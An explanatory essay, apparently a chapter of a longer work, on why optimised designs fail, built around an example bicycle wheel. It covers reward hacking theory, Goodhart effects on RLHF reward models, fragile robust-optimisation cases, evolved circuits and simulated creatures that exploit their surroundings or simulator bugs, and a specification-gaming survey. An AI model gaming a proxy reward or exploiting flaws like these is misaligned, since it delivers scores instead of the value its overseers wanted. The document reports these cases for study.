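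"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have two rooms cleaned than one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy and lower on the true reward.

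Small differences in value can determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is safe when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but not when it can also act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The first has the higher proxy score, 0.5 against 0.4, but the second is worth more to the owner, 1.4 against 0.5.

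Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour. The result still holds when the system is limited to behaviours that score close to the best on the proxy. If the system instead chooses from a finite list of behaviours that are not all effectively the same, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant, though it may not be one that anybody would think of using.

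The definition is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable even if its only flaw is a low score for some behaviour that would be excellent in reality, and an optimiser is unlikely to come across that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues accept this and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built faulty proxies for several environments and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety for nearly all proxies, but it doesn't show how often one will go wrong.

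In an early case of a hacked proxy, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program in 1998 to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. It earned reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal and lost none on the rest. If a lap brings the bicycle 30 metres closer and then 30 metres further away, 34 laps earn more than riding straight to a goal one kilometre away. With an equal penalty for moving away, each lap would have earned a net reward of zero.

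### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

A proxy's error is the gap between its score and the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the result of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of these errors, meaning how quickly very large ones become rare. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

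Very large errors are extremely rare when the errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, but they occasionally occur when the errors are heavy-tailed. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

Suppose a program scores 100,000 wheels whose true strengths follow a bell curve with an average of 1,000 newtons and a standard deviation of 100. If the scoring errors also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 50, the wheel with the top score will have a true strength of about 1,390 newtons, which is less than its score but far above average. Now suppose instead that the scores are exact except for one wheel in 10,000, chosen at random, whose score is 10,000 newtons too high. About ten wheels will have this error, and one of them will almost certainly get the top score. It will be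 the strongest of the ten, but because they were chosen at random, its true strength will be only about 1,150 newtons.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result of this kind for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts people's ratings. They usually penalise the language model for drifting far from its original behaviour. In the proof, if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high reward while hardly drifting and being no more useful than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, relaxing the penalty lets true usefulness grow without limit.

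Kwa and colleagues then examined two fairly small open reward models, using tens of thousands of pieces of random or machine-written text. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They caution that future reward models might be different, and that errors are probably not independent of usefulness in practice.

When a proxy leaves out a competing property, its error is no longer independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out two cases without this independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the first, true value and error both follow bell curves, and true value varies more. Selecting for ever higher scores then increases the true value without limit, even if true value and error are correlated. In the second, the errors are heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to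 occur where true value is low. Selecting for high scores then drives the average true value towards zero, and it falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. In their formula, with the smallest possible error set at 1, selecting for scores above 10 leaves an average true value of about 1/100 for one heavy tail and about 1/1,000 for a lighter one. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that the heaviness of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome.

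The 1,000 g wheel is a simpler example of the same thing. The proxy's error is exactly the value of the two properties it leaves out, which is never more than 44.7. Because the error has a fixed limit, it has no heavy tail, yet optimising the proxy still lowers the true value by 18.5. The error shrinks from 31.6 to zero during the optimisation, because the wheel ends up with no fatigue life or corrosion margin.

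## Why do optimised designs fail when conditions differ from those assumed?

The rider asked for the lightest wheel that holds 981 newtons, so she gets one with no strength to spare. If the wheel could hold 1,100 newtons, the program could make it lighter, so it keeps removing metal until the wheel fails just above 981. The added weight of a heavy coat is then enough to break it.

A safety margin takes metal that could be removed to improve the score, as do properties the objective leaves out, so the program removes the margin even when the objective includes the right property. Two of Ford's test wheels held about 4,400 newtons, more than four times what the rider asked for. Her score treats the metal that provides over three-quarters of that strength as waste. The program also removes any margin against conditions she didn't mention, for which the constraint sets no minimum.

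### How small a change can be enough

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) measured this fragility in 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection for testing optimisation software. All were linear programmes, in which the score and every constraint are weighted sums of the quantities the software chooses. Many of the weights are numbers such as 8.598819, which probably came from measurements or forecasts and are unlikely to be right to seven digits.

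*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports a test of 90 optimisation problems. Researchers solved each problem as written, then changed the uncertain numbers at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the solution still met its constraints. In 13 of the problems, the solution missed at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required value, and in six of those by more than 100%. The largest miss was 210,000%, in a problem called PILOT4.

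The book prints one of PILOT4's constraints in full, and simple arithmetic shows why small errors break it. At the best solution, the constraint requires one quantity to exceed the sum of seven others by at least 23.4. The single quantity is 104,958.3 and the sum is 104,934.9, so the difference is 23.4, the minimum allowed. If the true weights in the sum are all 0.1% larger, the sum grows by about 105, and the solution misses the constraint by four and a half times the required amount. Random errors of up to 0.1% break the constraint half the time, as expected when a solution is exactly at the limit. In 18% of trials, the solution misses by more than 150% of the required amount.

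The other 77 problems did not fail on this scale, and the researchers had to guess which numbers were uncertain. But the score alone is not enough to tell whether a solution is fragile.

A structure can be just as sensitive to changed conditions. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) designed an arm of thin bars, attached to a wall at one end, to be as stiff as possible for a fixed total weight under a single load. They measured stiffness by compliance, which is roughly the force multiplied by the distance the loaded points move, so lower is better. When they replaced the load with an unplanned one only 1% as large, compliance was 17 times as high. A hundredth of the force therefore moved the arm about 1,700 times as far. The flat bicycle wheel is similarly vulnerable to small loads it was not designed for.

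### Several failures at the same load

Structures can fail in more than one way, and optimisation tends to make the different failures occur at similar loads. Engineers have known of this danger since at least 1972, when J. M. T. Thompson published "Optimization as a generator of structural instability".

One example is an aircraft panel with a thin skin and stiffening ribs. Squeezing it from the ends can make the whole panel bow like a ruler, or make the skin between the ribs ripple. Moving metal from the skin to the ribs raises the load at which the panel bows but lowers the load at which the skin ripples. The panel is only as strong as the lower of these, so an optimiser keeps moving metal until the two loads are equal. According to the theory for a perfect panel, this is the best design for its weight.

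No real panel is perfectly straight. If a panel starts with a slight bow, the skin on the inside of the bend takes extra compression and ripples early. Rippled skin resists less, so the panel bows further and can collapse well below the load at which bowing or rippling alone would make it fail. This large loss of strength from a small flaw is called imperfection sensitivity. If the loads that cause bowing and rippling were far apart, the panel would still be stiff against one when it began to fail by the other.

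The theory goes back to the doctoral thesis that the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter completed during the Second World War. For one common type of sudden buckling, the fraction of strength lost is proportional to the size of the flaw raised to the power 2/3. A flaw an eighth as large still reduces strength by a quarter as much, so careful manufacture helps less than one might hope. *Happy Catastrophe* (Champneys, Dodwell and colleagues, 2019) gives the classic example of a thin cylinder squeezed along its length, a shape that interests rocket designers. Small flaws or shocks make it buckle well below the load that theory predicts for a perfect cylinder. Even without optimisation, a cylinder has many buckling patterns at nearly the same load.

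Butler, Lillico and colleagues crushed five aluminium panels that a program had optimised using theory for perfect panels (*Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*). In every panel, the final failure showed significant interaction between different kinds of buckling. They tested no ordinary panels, so the results can't show how much better one would have done.

The rider's wheel is likely to have the same problem. The program would thin the rim until it nearly folded at 981 newtons and leave just enough spoke tension to keep the bottom spoke tight at that load. But a slack spoke no longer braces the rim, so a rim slightly out of true would probably fold at a lower load than either calculation gives.

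Designers can also include imperfection sensitivity in the score. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, minimised it together with the cost of material in a deliberately simple example. *Performance Enhancement of Slender Structures* (2024) describes work in which optimisers searched for shape changes that make a structure less sensitive to flaws, and notes that minor changes are often enough.

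### Firebreaks where sparks are likely

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle use the title phrase for designs that are robust to the disturbances their designers planned for but extremely sensitive to others. Their example is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A planner knows where sparks are likely, but not where the next one will land, and decides which squares to plant. One spark then lands. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The score is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

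A line of empty squares makes a firebreak, but each empty square means one fewer tree. The best plan therefore has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. For a version of this model, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) calculated in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that the area of a patch between firebreaks should vary as p^(−2/3), where p is the chance of a spark there. Patches should therefore be a hundred times larger where sparks are a thousand times rarer.

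Carlson and Doyle's planned forests kept trees on more than 90% of the grid, while in a random forest of that density a single spark would usually burn almost everything. But one tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire cross. The large patches were safe only because sparks seldom fell there, so if sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones.

Newman and colleagues found that maximising the average yield allows rare fires that destroy nearly the whole forest, even when the sparks land as expected. They then changed the score to penalise large losses more than proportionately. On a larger grid, the strongest penalty they tried reduced the chance of losing everything to zero and lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888. They suggest that the smaller patches in these new designs would also limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks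 and from changes in where sparks land, but they did not test this.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest isn't a realistic model of any particular system. They also used it to explain why the sizes of many disasters follow a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that the model produces this power law only by assuming other power laws. The fragility doesn't depend on the power law, because it comes from putting firebreaks only where the planner expects fires.

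### Two circuits that used their surroundings

Engineers can avoid simulator errors by scoring designs on real hardware, but a laboratory still provides only one set of conditions. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to output a high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a low voltage for the other. The algorithm could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

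The algorithm kept 50 candidate wirings at a time. It loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays voltages. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

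Thompson found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Conventional designers restrict such interactions so that they can understand a circuit part by part.

During the run, the chip stayed within about five degrees of 31.2 °C. Thompson later warmed it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on how fast its parts reacted, which changes with temperature.

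The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another wiring from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson did not try the circuit on a second, nominally identical chip in this experiment, but he worried that it might not work there at all, because every chip has slightly different delays.

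In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell describe how Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It had to run at 25 kHz without capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through programmable switches and tested each circuit on a real board. Random circuits hardly ever oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise, to give the search somewhere to start. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

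Some other circuits got high scores without oscillating. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond test to score well. Away from those computers, the circuits would have had nothing to amplify.

The problem was partly the score, which rewarded amplified noise. But even the circuits that did oscillate depended on their surroundings. Some worked until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the measuring oscilloscope as a path to earth and stopped working without it.

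To remedy this problem in his own circuit, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on all of about ten chips from separate batches, kept at different temperatures and run at varying supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip at one temperature would then score badly.

### Designing for the worst case

Robust optimisation applies a similar idea mathematically. The designer states a set of possible conditions, and the optimiser looks for the design with the best worst case over the whole set. If x is the design, u is one combination of conditions and U is the set, the problem is:

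minimise over x: max f₀(x, u) over all u in U, subject to fᵢ(x, u) ≤ bᵢ for every u in U and every i

The wheel's mass doesn't depend on the conditions, so for the rider only the constraint changes. Let P(x, s) be the downward load at which wheel x fails while a side force of s newtons pushes on the rim. If she wants protection against side forces of up to 250 newtons in either direction, she can write:

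minimise mass(x), subject to 981 / P(x, s) ≤ 1 for every s from −250 to 250

A flat wheel no longer meets the request, so the program has to brace it.

The same method can protect against changes in the wheel itself. Side strength varies roughly as T(1 − T/T_c), so a new wheel is strongest when its spoke tension T is half of T_c, the tension that buckles the rim. Suppose that spokes work loose in use and can lose up to 30% of their tension. With T_c set at 1, the table compares that choice with the best worst case:

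| Tension when new | Side strength when new | Side strength after losing 30% of tension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.228 |
| 0.59 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Tightening the spokes to 59% of T_c reduces the new wheel's side strength by about 3% and makes the loosened wheel about 6% stronger. The gain is small because strength peaks smoothly at the original optimum, so changing the tension near that point reduces strength only slightly.

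Designing for a range of conditions can improve reliability greatly when a small change would make the original optimum fail. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski redesigned their arm of thin bars to withstand any stray load up to a tenth of the main one. Its compliance under the main load rose by only 0.24%. Its worst compliance under any of the loads considered was 1.003, compared with more than 3,360 for the original design. In the NETLIB problems, protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the score by as much as 1%.

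Robustness sometimes requires a larger loss of performance than this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed a 40-ring antenna to minimise its response in unwanted directions. Without errors in the ring settings, the calculated response was 0.018 for the ordinary optimum and 0.065 for a robust design, more than three times as high. But errors of just 0.1% raised the ordinary design's figure to at least 97, while the robust design's hardly changed. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, report a more general trade-off in a class of networks, where no design can be best for both robustness and performance.

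An older and simpler protection is to add margin to the finished design. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, engineers commonly make parts such as the bars of a bridge 30 to 50% thicker than calculated. Extra thickness helps a wheel carry a heavier rider, but making the spokes of a flat wheel 50% thicker doesn't change its flat shape. MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, part of the manual for a commercial optimiser, warns that a fragile solution sometimes has to be completely reshaped.

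Robust optimisation can adapt a design to varying conditions, but only those in a set chosen in advance. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the real conditions fall within that set. For example, the lightest wheel that withstands a side force of 250 newtons may fail at 260.

Protection against one condition can also reduce the margin against another. In the spoke example, the set of conditions includes loosening but not tightening. Hard braking heats an aluminium rim, which expands and tightens the spokes. With the spokes at half of T_c, their tension would have to double before the rim buckled, but at 59% of T_c a rise of about 70% would be enough. The rider could add heat to the set, and then kerbs and potholes, but each addition might make the wheel somewhat heavier, and no bicycle wheel could withstand some conditions, such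 as being run over by a lorry.

Engineers still choose by hand which conditions to include in an optimisation. *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks*, an editorial from February 2026, describes a study that optimised a grid of wind power plants to lose less output when the wind is uncertain or when someone attacks the communication nodes between plants. The optimiser would allow for ice on the blades only if an engineer included it as a separate condition.

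## What goes wrong when designs are scored in a simulator?

Even if the rider lists every condition that matters, she can't build and break thousands of wheels, so her program has to simulate how each one would behave. The simulator will overrate the strength of some wheels and underrate others. If an engineer simulates a single wheel, the error could go in either direction. But a program that keeps the highest-scoring of thousands will probably choose a wheel that the simulator overrated.

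### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. The estimates of their value are right on average, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect its value to fall 0.85 short of the estimate.

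The disappointment grows with the number of options. Suppose that every wheel the program considers really holds 1,000 newtons, and that the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50:

| Wheels scored | Average score of the winner | True strength of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,042 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,125 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,193 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,243 | 1,000 |

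Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this overestimate a "selection tax". They prove that for errors of this general kind it is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the spread of the errors and N is the number of candidates. This bound grows slowly but without limit as N increases.

Real candidates also differ in true strength, which makes the winner's score more trustworthy. In the earlier example of 100,000 wheels, true strengths varied twice as much as the errors, and error accounted for only a fifth of the winner's lead over the average wheel. Late in a search, though, the remaining candidates are often nearly equal. If the standard deviation is 10 for their true strengths and 50 for the errors, error accounts for 96% of the winner's lead. Smith and Winkler also found that disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. This pattern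 still held after they corrected some of their paper's figures in 2007.

The rider's program looks for the lightest wheel that the simulator passes at 981 newtons. Suppose that weaker wheels are lighter, and that the program tries 10,000 wheels at each level of strength. A wheel that really holds 800 newtons passes only if the simulator overestimates its strength by at least 181 newtons, which happens about once in 7,000 tries. So one or two of these wheels will pass, and because they are lighter than the wheels that really hold 981 newtons, the program will pick one that would collapse under a rider of about 82 kg.

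Random errors like these are the mildest kind. Many simulators consistently overrate designs with a particular feature. The program can then move towards that feature step by step, as it would towards a real improvement, rather than finding overrated designs by chance.

### Checkerboards

Topology optimisation, the method behind Martin's bicycle wheel, divides a block into small elements and chooses which ones to fill with material. The simplest software works out how far the part bends by calculating how each element's corners move and using a simple formula to estimate the movement between them. With square elements, the resulting design often has patches where solid and empty squares alternate like a chessboard.

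Sigmund and Petersson's *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (1998) reports that researchers once thought these patches were some kind of optimal fine structure. Two papers from the mid-1990s showed that the software was overestimating how stiff the patches are.

The mistake happens where two solid squares touch only at a corner. They share one calculated point there, so the software treats them as firmly joined. If the whole patch stretches evenly, the two squares pull on that point with equal and opposite forces. These forces balance, and the software calculates that the patch, which uses half the metal of a solid piece, is half as stiff. In a real part, almost no metal would connect the squares, and the patch would fold or break apart.

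Many programs allow partly filled elements during the search but discourage them by making stiffness proportional to the cube of density, so a half-filled element has only an eighth of the stiffness of a solid one. A checkerboard uses the same amount of metal as an even layer of half-filled elements, but the software gives it half the stiffness of solid metal and so scores it four times as well.

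Some commercial programs smooth the final picture automatically, which hides the checkerboard pattern without correcting the calculation. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this. Elements with eight or nine calculated points instead of four mostly prevent checkerboards, but need much more computing time. A filter takes less computing time, and averages the information guiding each element's changes with that of its eight neighbours. It works well, though Sigmund and Petersson object that the designer no longer knows exactly which problem the software is solving.

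*HoneyTop90* (2022) replaces the squares with hexagons, which never meet only at a corner. In its test on a beam, square elements produced checkerboards at both grid sizes, while hexagons produced none. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) proves that a finer grid also removes the pattern if the software limits how rapidly material and empty space can alternate.

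### Energy from nowhere

Simulators of moving things advance in small time steps. The simplest method, the Euler method, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, it multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, too little to notice over a short run. If the weight bounces fifty times as fast, the energy grows by 25% per step, or about ninefold in ten steps.

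In the 1990s, Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to design virtual swimming creatures. Some of them twitched small body parts very quickly, and the simulator's accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts.

In another of these accounts, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have very few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. This gave the robots extra energy, which they used to vibrate across the floor. To stop this, the researchers raised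 the minimum size, added damping where a robot touches the ground, and changed how the simulator set the length of its time steps.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored it partly on keeping the forces low. The search almost immediately produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The controllers were creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the values rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded perfectly gentle landings, although the forces would presumably have broken up a real aircraft.

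These three failures came from errors in the calculation, but a simulator can also leave out a law of nature. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and had a well-vetted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model had probably been vetted on arrangements that a chemist might encounter. Similarly, a wheel simulator that ignores buckling may be very accurate for ordinary rims, because none of them is thin enough to buckle early.

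Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as earlier designs but contained a lens over 20 metres thick. The problem was a missing limit on thickness rather than a fault in the simulator, so the remedy is to add that constraint.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often searches exploit simulators. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, but these can't show how often it happens either. They argue, though, that false assumptions of this kind will matter outside simulators too. The designers of a system that manages road traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the traffic network's software has no security flaws the system could exploit.

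### Learned scores for unfamiliar designs

Accurate simulators are often slow, so engineers train a model on previously tested designs and use it to predict the scores of new ones. Regenwetter and colleagues used safety factors predicted this way in their search for lighter bicycle frames. In offline model-based optimisation, the designer searches using only a fixed set of past results, without running new tests.

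Suppose the rider has measured the sideways stiffness of wheels with bracing angles between five and seven degrees. For a fixed amount of spoke metal, the true stiffness is sin²(2a) as a fraction of its maximum, where a is the bracing angle. This gives 3.0% at five degrees and 5.9% at seven. A straight line through those two values is a simple learned model, and at six degrees it is within 3% of the truth. Now a program searches for the stiffest wheel:

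| Bracing angle | Predicted stiffness | True stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| 6° | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| 45° | 60% | 100% |
| 90° | 124% | 0% |

The program picks 90 degrees, where the spokes run parallel to the axle and never reach the rim. The model is accurate for every wheel the rider has tested, but it scores the best wheel too low and gives the worst one the highest score.

*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) observes that an optimiser tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data, because the prediction error there makes them score better than they should. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) points out that these errors can also build up as the search moves further from the data. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*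 (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs as the main source of error in offline model-based optimization.

As a simple remedy, the glider project rejected any new wing that was too far from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. Other researchers train the model to give lower scores to unfamiliar designs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes a third approach, which trains a generative model to propose promising designs directly instead of searching for the highest score. Staying near the data can rule out better designs, though. If the rider's program had to stay within a degree of her measurements, it would avoid the useless wheel at 90 degrees but miss the peak in stiffness at 45.

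Ma and Zhao prove that a model can have a nearly perfect R², the usual measure of how well predictions fit, and still rank the worst candidate first, so it is unsafe to trust a model because it has predicted well so far. For example, suppose a model scores 100,000 wheels exactly, except the weakest, which it overrates by 1,000 newtons and so ranks first. If the true strengths have a standard deviation of 100 newtons, the model's R² is 0.999.

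Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples. They trained 432 models on tasks for which they already knew the true score of every candidate, such as choosing among 15,625 neural network designs. In the worst case, the correlation between ranking the models by R² and ranking them by the quality of their choices was only 0.33. They also tried a different check, in which they repeatedly gave a model a fresh batch of candidates, let it choose a winner, and tested the winners. This check did much better when they took enough measurements, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

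Testing winners is a better way to find a model's errors than testing a random sample, because the search favors designs that the model overrates. If a model badly overrates one design in 10,000, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly miss the problem. But if each winner is the top scorer among 1,000 designs, up to about a tenth of the winners may be badly overrated, and testing a few dozen of them would probably reveal it.

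### From simulated robots to real ones

Researchers who evolve robot controllers in simulation call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether adding random noise to a simulator would narrow it. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, and measured its sensors and motors carefully to build the simulator. They then evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and moving towards a lamp, with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much. Finally, they ran each controller on the real robot and rated, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

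| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure is an average of only five controllers, and the researchers gave the ratings themselves, but the individual failures help explain the pattern. One controller evolved without noise circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off course, and it hit things because the controller ignored the sensors on one side.

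One light-seeking controller failed for the opposite reason. It relied on more noise than the real robot had. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the readings from its two light sensors were both slightly too low to drive it forward. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings high enough, and the robot moved on. The real robot mostly jittered on the spot.

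Domain randomisation extends this idea from noise to the physics. Before each training trial, the software picks new values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength. Let S(x, ξ) be the score of controller x in a simulator with settings ξ. Ordinary training maximises S(x, ξ₀) for one best guess ξ₀, whereas domain randomisation maximises the average of S(x, ξ) over many settings. Robust optimisation maximises the lowest score over those settings instead.

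Suppose a walking robot can exploit a flaw in the simulator that appears at only one value of friction. The exploit scores 100 at that value and 10 at any other, while a normal gait scores 60 at every value. If training fixes friction at that value, it favours the exploit. If training uses ten values equally often, including that one, the exploit averages only 19, so training favours the normal gait.

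But if the flaw is present at every value of friction, the trick still averages 100. Domain randomisation helps with quantities that the designer knows are uncertain, but not with an error common to every version of the simulator, such as a number that overflows or a missing law of physics. However much the rider varied the stiffness of her spokes, the thin rim would still score well in a simulator without buckling. Khepera's results with double noise also suggest that too much variation can be as harmful as too little.

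### A walking robot and an antenna

Some designs found in simulators do work when people build them. In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues scored a soft robot only on its average forward speed. Their program started with a block containing randomly placed holes and muscles, and used gradient descent to change both. After ten simulations, it had a legged robot that walked half its own length per second. This took 26 seconds on a laptop, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Instant Evolution*.

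The team cast the robot in silicone rubber and pumped air in and out of it to work its muscles. Over six runs, it moved significantly further than a robot with an unoptimised shape did over five, so the legs that scored well in the simulator also helped the real robot move.

With such a short specification, the success depended a good deal on how the team set up the test. They coated the robot and the floor with cornstarch so that the friction would match the simulator's, raked the cornstarch between runs, and placed the robot between two rails to keep it straight, though they say it could walk without the rails. Because they adjusted the real conditions to match the simulator, the test could show whether the simulated walk was physically possible, but not whether the robot could cross a carpet. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that they improved only speed and left reliability, safety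 and energy use for later work.

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes an evolutionary algorithm that bent and joined wires to design an antenna for the mission's three satellites, each about half a metre across. The mission's engineers had specified that the antenna must send a strong enough signal in every direction from 40 to 80 degrees off its axis, reflect little power back at two frequencies, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm wide and high.

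The team took precautions against misleading simulator scores. For each design, the program simulated several copies with slightly different angles and wire thicknesses, to mimic building errors, and counted only the worst score. It also aimed for a slightly stronger signal than the mission required, to allow for errors in the simulation. To save time, the search treated the satellite as an infinitely wide metal plate, so the team checked its best designs again on a plate of the satellite's real size and shape.

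Lohn and colleagues then built two antennas and tested them in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. They report that the better one met the requirements, although it reflected slightly more power than allowed, which they blamed on the test equipment. Feldt's braking controller would have failed the first realistic check of this kind. Engineers can also simulate a small wire antenna very accurately, which probably helped. A soft robot on a loose surface is harder to simulate accurately.

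Even so, the antenna that passed these tests never flew. During its final checks, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, where the satellites also needed a signal within 40 degrees of the axis. The antenna had four identical arms, and this symmetry prevented it from sending a signal straight along its axis. The chamber tests couldn't have identified this as a fault because nobody had asked for a signal there.

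Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how the team switched to a single arm and changed the score to suit the new orbit. The team also ruled out branching wires, which had proved hard to build precisely, and rewarded an even signal all the way round, because the satellites would be spinning about 40 times a minute. Within a month they had a new prototype, which passed its chamber test and went into space on 22 March 2006. On a model of the satellite, two evolved antennas reached an efficiency of 93%, against 38% for two conventional ones. However, the contractor had designed the conventional antenna for the original orbit and a somewhat different signal pattern.

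## Why can't the missing conditions simply be written down?

The antenna's designers could correct their specification because they learned from the new orbit what was missing. The rider wants to finish hers before the search starts. She could write a long list that included corners, kerbs, salt, heat, the tools in her garage and the width of her fork, but she would have no way to tell whether it was complete.

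The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called the difficulty of listing every condition the qualification problem. It arose from his plan for a program with common sense, which would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and act only after proving that it should. Such a program might need a rule that a boat can cross a river. For a rowboat, the rule holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition, and each one added makes the rule more accurate but harder to use, because the program has to establish all of them before it can act.

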